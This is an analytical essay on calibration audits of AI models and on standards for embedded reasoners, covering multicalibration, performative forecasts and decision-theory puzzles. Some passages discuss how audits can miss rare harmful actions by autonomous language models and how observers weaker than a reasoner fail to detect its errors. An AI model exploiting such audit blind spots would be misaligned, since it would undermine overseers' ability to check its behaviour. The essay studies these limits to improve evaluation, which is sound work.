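No developer or outside auditor appears to have published a multicalibration audit of a frontier model. Even overall calibration is rarely reported. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a complete survey. To audit short answers, an auditor needs a way to mark each answer and a way to obtain a confidence for it, and most benchmarks already contain both. Open-ended answers are harder to audit because neither correctness nor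 confidence has an agreed definition for them.

Such an audit could show that a model fails, because a clear calibration error in one group, confirmed on fresh data, proves that the model is not multicalibrated for any class containing that group. Passing the audit proves much less, since the result covers only the groups and the kind of data that the auditor examined.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, because each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantees of practical algorithms therefore cover only the groups that someone listed or that the search found. The theory also includes tests far more complicated than conjunctions.

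Small groups make the estimates noisy. In the medical data, a group with 0.5% of the people would have about 55 members. If 17% of such a group have the outcome on average, chance alone moves the observed frequency by about 5 percentage points. Searching for the worst group adds to the problem, because it favors groups with large chance errors. An auditor who tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Chance therefore probably accounts for part of the worst-group errors of about 0.08 that remained for the better models.

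The method used to estimate calibration can also create errors. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined deepfake video detectors, and its preliminary version found significant differences in calibration between groups of people. These differences disappeared after the study fixed its estimator, which had mishandled tied scores. Suppose every case receives a score of 0.5 and half the outcomes are 1. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but if the file lists all the 1s first, an estimator that splits the cases into two equal bins in file order will find a gap of 0.5 in each bin. The corrected study still could not rule out real differences, because 70 people were too few to detect gaps of the likely size.

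One remedy is to search for miscalibrated groups in one part of the data and measure their calibration in another. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) assigns whole hospitals to separate sets for development, discovery and audit. It finalizes the list of suspected groups before using any outcomes from the audit set, so chance errors in the discovery data cannot count as evidence. This makes a discovered failure more credible but does not show that the search found them all.

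An auditor must also decide whether calibration is the right property to measure. Except in special cases, a predictor calibrated in two groups cannot also have equal error rates in both. Suppose a predictor calibrated in both groups gives everyone a risk of either 0.2 or 0.6, and a doctor treats those with 0.6. If half of one group and a quarter of the other receive 0.6, she treats 33% of the healthy people in the first group and 14% in the second, a difference that a multicalibration audit would not detect.

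Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that language models acting on their own can take very unlikely actions that standard calibration measures will miss. If a model takes a harmful action once in 100,000 runs, an audit of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it.

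## Whether the standard suits a reasoner that is part of its world

An auditor can check a predictor from outside, using files whose outcomes did not depend on its predictions. But when a reasoner acts in the world it predicts, people can examine it and respond to it, and its forecasts and choices change some of the outcomes it is trying to predict.

### Reasoners inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant introduce the distinction with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only on a screen and acts on only through a controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives in the real world and is part of what she is trying to predict and change. An embedded reasoner is like Emmy. It has no fixed channels between itself and its surroundings, is smaller than its world, is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and can reason about and alter itself. AIXI,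 Hutter's idealised agent, is like Alexei.

A predictor can be part of its world to a greater or lesser degree. A hospital's risk score is a small program that does not model itself, but it affects the outcomes it predicts because doctors act on its output.

### The argument for tests

Demski and Garrabrant's point about size and the results of Dwork and colleagues together suggest an argument for holding an embedded reasoner to a class of tests:

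1. A reasoner inside its world cannot predict with a complete and true model of that world.
2. Its predictions should answer to a standard that it can meet without such a model.
3. A predictor can pass a class of tests at a size that depends on the tests and the tolerance, however complicated the world is.
4. No reasoner with the same computing power would notice the errors that the tests miss.

One objection is that a true model need not be large, since the laws of a world might fit on a few pages and a program can contain a full description of itself. But a reasoner must also work out what its model implies. If the reasoner is part of the world, predicting the next event may require it to simulate itself running that same simulation. Demski and Garrabrant note that two agents who try to predict each other by running each other's programs fall into an infinite loop. A reflective oracle,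 an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, avoids the loop, but no ordinary program can compute such an oracle.

One could also reject the demand for an attainable standard. Closeness to the true probabilities ranks imperfect predictors even if none of them reaches the truth, and Demski and Garrabrant study AIXI without expecting anyone to run it. But a reasoner cannot measure its distance from the truth, because its loss mixes its own errors with the randomness of events. It can estimate from outcomes how far it violates a test, and it can compare its loss with that of rival predictors, neither of which requires a true model. So the demand for an attainable standard is not by itself a reason to prefer tests to best-in-class loss.

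### Observers who ask questions

The known bounds on the reasoner's size are modest when observers see only its predictions for the cases that come up. Observers in the same world may also query the reasoner or read its program, and the known bounds then grow exponentially or faster as the tolerance shrinks.

With the known constructions, a reasoner with a trillion gates can keep the advantage of every million-gate observer below about 0.0007 if the observers see only samples. If each observer can also ask for the reasoner's predictions on ten other cases, these constructions guarantee only about 0.2. In both cases the bound does not depend on the world, so the claim is still literally true. But a reasoner cannot grow to whatever size the bound requires, and a tolerance of 0.2 allows very poor predictions.

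A defender can reply that most observers would make little use of such access. An observer who questions the reasoner in advance and remembers only a short summary gains almost nothing over one who sees samples. The damaging worlds are those where answers to easy cases help an observer check hard ones, as in the population of clique problems. Long calculations have this structure too, so the problem is not confined to artificial examples.

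The bound also shows only that a suitable predictor exists. The reasoner still has to find it, and searching for a test that a candidate predictor fails can be as hard as breaking a cipher. The reasoner can restrict itself to tests it knows how to search, but then the standard depends on how well it learns.

### Observers as large as the reasoner

The claim that no equally powerful reasoner would notice the errors is the weakest part of the argument. With a tolerance of 0.01, the standard construction gives a predictor about 5,000 times larger than the tests it passes, so passing them doesn't show that a reasoner of the predictor's size would miss its errors. Dwork and Tankala explain why some gap like this seemed unavoidable.

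Suppose a function is drawn at random from a suitable family whose members need somewhat larger circuits than the predictor's, by a factor of roughly the length of the input. With high probability, no circuit of the predictor's size agrees with this function noticeably more or less than half the time. If the function determines the outcomes, a test that computes it and accepts when the outcome agrees will accept every real outcome but only about half of the simulated ones. So for every predictor size, there is a world in which all predictors of that size fail some moderately larger test.

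Another lower bound applies to predictors that use the tests only as ready-made components. Such a predictor must run the tests on the order of 1/ε² times, where ε is the tolerance. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 times for a tolerance of 0.01.

Dwork and Tankala's supersimulators only partly solve this problem, because the size they need depends on the world, while an embedded reasoner's size is fixed. Such a reasoner can therefore defensibly claim only that no reasoner several thousand times smaller would notice its errors. This is less reassuring when it deals with its equals than when it deals with much weaker observers.

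### New kinds of cases

The basic definitions of outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration average over a fixed distribution, whereas an embedded reasoner keeps meeting new situations, some of which its own actions cause. Online forecasting doesn't assume a fixed distribution, but its guarantee covers only the rounds already played.

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, adapt another remedy, which prepares for a class of shifts in advance. They weight the losses used in the tests so that some inputs count more, and a predictor that passes also does well on any population those weights describe. If a shift can make some cases up to ten times more common, their bound on the predictor's size rises by a factor of 100. The method assumes that the chance of the outcome for a given input stays the same, and it cannot cover inputs that had no chance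 of occurring before the shift.

### Disasters inside the tolerance

Suppose a disaster is certain in 0.5% of cases, and a predictor gives it probability 0 in those cases but is exactly right in all others. Since a test's weights lie between −1 and 1, every test's violation is at most 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.01, the predictor passes every test, even those that require unlimited computing power.

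Almost anyone would notice these errors eventually. Suppose an observer watches 1,000 cases and rejects the outcomes if any event with predicted probability 0 occurs. This observer rejects the real outcomes with probability 0.993 and never rejects simulated ones. The usual argument guarantees a tolerance of 0.01 against observers who see 1,000 cases at once by requiring a tolerance of 0.00001 on single cases, which makes the size bound a million times larger.

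The errors can also cause large losses. Suppose a disaster causes a loss of 1,000 and a precaution that prevents it causes a loss of 1. The average loss per case is 5 if the disasters are ignored and 0.005 if the precaution is taken only where it is needed. The tests scale losses so that the largest possible loss is 1, which shrinks this difference to about 0.005, within the tolerance.

A designer who suspects which cases are dangerous can give them more weight. Treating the 0.5% as a population of their own requires a weight of 200, which multiplies the size bound by 40,000. Or she can require the same accuracy within every group above some minimum size, which takes more data as the groups get smaller. Both methods work only if the class of tests can already pick out the dangerous cases and the data contain some disasters.

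Cross-entropy loss penalizes this error much more, since an event with predicted probability 0 brings an infinite loss when it happens. If the predictor is exactly right elsewhere, its excess loss stays below 0.01 only if it gives the disasters a probability of at least 0.135. A reasoner that must come within 0.01 of the best predictor in a class therefore cannot ignore the disasters if some member of the class correctly predicts both the disasters and everything else. At the same tolerance, the tests do not rule out ignoring the disasters.

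### Forecasts that change outcomes

Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who wants to show the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and build the road to contradict it. People react less strongly to most forecasts, but many forecasts still change what happens. School districts use early-warning systems to find students who may not graduate, and if extra help gets those students to graduate, the warnings will look mistaken.

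Kim and Perdomo call a setting outcome-performative if the input x comes from a fixed distribution and the outcome occurs with probability p\*(x, ŷ), where ŷ is the prediction or decision made for that case. The prediction can change the outcome for that case, but not which cases arise. For the moment, let ŷ be a public probability forecast v.

Suppose people stock up when they hear that a shortage is likely, so that a forecast of probability v makes the chance of a shortage 0.1 + 0.8v. A forecast of 0.3 then leads to a shortage 34% of the time, and a forecast of 0.9 leads to one 82% of the time. The only forecast that matches the resulting frequency is 0.5, the solution of v = 0.1 + 0.8v. A forecaster who starts at 0.3 and keeps replacing her forecast with the observed frequency moves to 0.34, then 0.372, and so on towards 0.5.

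Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that calibrated public forecasts can exist. If the chance of an event varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the chance that results from publishing it. The proofs did not provide an efficient way to find such a forecast.

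Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find forecasts that pass the tests even if people react abruptly to them, as when a school helps every student whose forecast is below some threshold. His method runs an online forecasting algorithm, such as a defensive forecaster, for n rounds. In each round, it publishes a forecast and records the outcome that follows. The final predictor picks one of the n rounds at random and forecasts as the method would have in that round.

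The method works because the online guarantee holds for any outcomes, including those that react to the forecasts. After a million rounds with 100 tests that vary continuously with the forecast, Perdomo's bound implies that every violation is below about 0.022 with probability at least 0.99. The forecaster learns by publishing forecasts to real people, so its early mistakes affect them.

### Accurate but harmful forecasts

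A forecast can pass the tests and still be a bad one to publish. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the probability that a bank will fail within a year. If the forecast is below 0.3, depositors leave their money in, and the bank fails 2% of the time. If it is 0.3 or more, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails 90% of the time.

| Forecast | Chance that the bank then fails | Average error | Expected squared loss |
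|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |

The forecasts 0.02 and 0.9 both pass every possible test, because the bank fails with exactly the predicted probability after each one. An observer who saw only the 0.9 forecasts and the failures that followed could conclude that the newspaper was an excellent judge of a weak bank.

Perdomo distinguishes two properties. A predictor is performatively stable if no alternative in a benchmark class has a lower loss on the outcomes this predictor brings about. It is performatively optimal if no alternative has a lower loss when each is judged on the outcomes it would bring about. The forecast of 0.9 is stable, since a forecast of 0.02 would have a loss of 0.86 on the outcomes that 0.9 brings about, but only 0.02 is optimal. Perdomo proves that a predictor that passes a suitable class of tests with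 tolerance ε is stable within 2ε for the squared loss, but passing implies nothing about optimality.

His own example is more extreme. The event has probability v + 0.01 if the forecast v is at most 0.5, and v − 0.01 if it is higher, so no fixed forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it makes errors that cancel, so she passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast, up to an arbitrarily small violation. Her squared loss is about 0.25, the worst possible here, while always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 gives a loss of 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, every constant forecast from 0 to 1 passes, so the tests can't be used to choose among them.

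A low squared loss is not always the right aim. A school that predicts graduation wants students to graduate, and it might accept a less accurate forecast that helped more of them graduate. When a forecast influences events, publishing it is an action, so the forecaster needs to know what each available forecast would cause.

### Actions not taken

Past outcomes may not show what would happen under a different forecast. Suppose the newspaper has always forecast a 0.9 chance of failure, and the bank has failed 90% of the time. A model that predicts a 90% failure rate regardless of the forecast matches this record perfectly. Its prediction for a forecast of 0.02 is badly wrong, but this error doesn't add to any violation of the standard because the newspaper has never made that forecast.

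Kim and Perdomo solve the problem for cases where someone can assign decisions at random. In their example, the input x and the decision ŷ are each 1 or −1, and the event has probability 0.9 when they are equal and 0.1 when they differ. If a coin toss determines each decision, the event occurs half the time for either input and half the time for either decision. A logistic regression on x and ŷ therefore predicts 0.5 for every combination of the two and gives no reason to prefer either decision.

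Their tests compare policies. For the rule that always sets the decision ŷ equal to the input x, the regression predicts that the event will occur 50% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. An auditor can estimate the true figure without deploying the rule, because the coin toss matched the rule in half of the data. The usual update then repairs the predictor. With the repaired predictor, someone who wants the event can set ŷ equal to x, and someone who wants to prevent it can set ŷ to the opposite value.

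Kim and Perdomo call such a predictor a performative omnipredictor, because the omniprediction guarantee then holds even for opposing losses. The predictor's size depends on the losses and rules, the number of possible decisions and the tolerance, but again not on the complexity of p\*.

This result requires random decisions, but an embedded reasoner usually chooses its actions for reasons. Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem shows how badly its beliefs about the alternatives can go wrong. An agent that knows its own program can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about how much money each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that is better, and otherwise takes the $10.

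If the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. It would then not take the $10, which would make the claim about the $10 true, because in logic an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. So the whole statement would be true if it were provable, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable, so with enough time the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Its predictions about events that actually occur are all correct, so no test on outcomes exposes its mistake about the $10.

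Adding a little uncertainty about its own actions does not solve the agent's problem. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. Its belief that going right leads to disaster is accurate in every case where the agent goes right, but is a bad guide to what would happen if it chose the right path with its circuits undamaged.

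A standard remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random. Demski and Garrabrant note that this works only if the agent cannot predict when it will happen. Otherwise it can treat the random trials as a separate kind of case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Even unpredictable trials can mislead when others respond to the agent's policy. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent might get away with stealing once at random, but it would lose the job if its policy were to steal. Because the outcome depends on the policy as well as the act, the function p\*(x, ŷ) cannot describe it, and data from random decisions would give the wrong answer.

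### The case for competing with a class of predictors

A reasoner without a true model can also aim for low loss relative to a class of predictors. With Bayesian updating, its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any hypothesis it considers by at most the natural logarithm of 1 over that hypothesis's initial weight. If that weight is one in a thousand, the excess is at most 6.9, however long the sequence. The errors that a fixed tolerance allows, however, can add up without limit. Demski and Garrabrant interpret AIXI's predictions in this way, as competing with every computable predictor, and their interpretation does not require the world to be computable.

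The same reasoner can make errors that any calibration test would detect. Suppose its two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time, with equal initial weights, and the coin is in fact fair. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes one hypothesis roughly 10³⁷ times as probable as the other. Which hypothesis is more probable keeps switching forever, because heads and tails keep overtaking each other. The reasoner nearly always forecasts about 0.7 or 0.3, although heads come up half the time after either forecast.

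The forecaster's loss is still within log 2 of the better hypothesis's loss, so the guarantee holds, but the class did not contain the right answer. Perdomo and Recht's method lets a forecaster achieve both smooth calibration and low squared loss.

Low prediction loss also does not imply good actions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that its hypotheses include the true environment.

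### The case for logical induction

Logical induction is the most natural fit for a reasoner that must think about itself, because a logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements about its own program and later beliefs, and nobody has to choose a class of tests in advance.

But these strengths hold only in the limit, and an embedded reasoner has to act in finite time. The known algorithm also needs far more computing power than the traders it resists, which is the same kind of gap as the one between predictors and tests.

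The criterion also doesn't settle what would follow from an action the agent never takes. Suppose a trader bets that taking the $10 would bring nothing, with the bet cancelled if the agent takes the $5. As long as the agent keeps taking the $5, the trader never loses money, and its bets can keep supporting a price that leads the agent to pass up the $10.

### The case for sets of hypotheses

Another approach, as in Kosoy's incomplete models, uses sets of probability distributions as hypotheses and judges an action by its worst expected result over the set. A hypothesis can then be correct without being complete. This directly addresses the problem that the reasoner is too small to model its whole world, which neither tests nor a list of fully specified hypotheses does in the same way.

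It also handles some rare disasters better than a single forecast does. Suppose the data show only that a disaster has a probability between 0 and 0.02. If the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and the precaution a loss of 1, the worst expected loss from ignoring the disaster is 20, so the reasoner takes the precaution. A single forecast of 0 could pass the tests with a tolerance of 0.02, and a reasoner relying on it would ignore the disaster.

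The weakness is excessive caution. If the reasoner knows that the $5 bill is worth $5 but has no evidence about what taking the $10 would bring, the worst case for taking the $10 is getting nothing, so it takes the $5. To try the $10, it needs another reason to explore or a narrower set of possible worlds. But if the set is broad enough to guarantee that it includes the true world, every action may look equally bad.

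### The case for Bayesian self-prediction

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* rejects the premise that an embedded reasoner cannot have a true hypothesis about its world, which is where the argument for tests starts. Its agents hold beliefs about universes that contain the agent itself, and they predict both their own actions and their observations. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This holds even when other agents are learning and the future differs from the past, so the theory does not assume a fixed distribution.

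An agent that predicts itself can use what it knows about its own behaviour as evidence about others. Suppose two identical agents must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting gives it more whatever the other does. An agent that predicts itself and its copy together expects the two to act alike, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

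The theory gives a reason to expect such correlations more generally. It assigns more weight to universes with short descriptions, and a universe with similar agents is shorter to describe than one whose agents have nothing in common. If agents of this kind have hypotheses that include the truth, each one's policy comes close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

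The hypotheses must include the agents themselves, and the construction that ensures this uses reflective oracles, so no physical computer can run it exactly. The convergence also covers only what actually happens, so an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may remain wrong, and its policy can be the best response to those mistaken beliefs.
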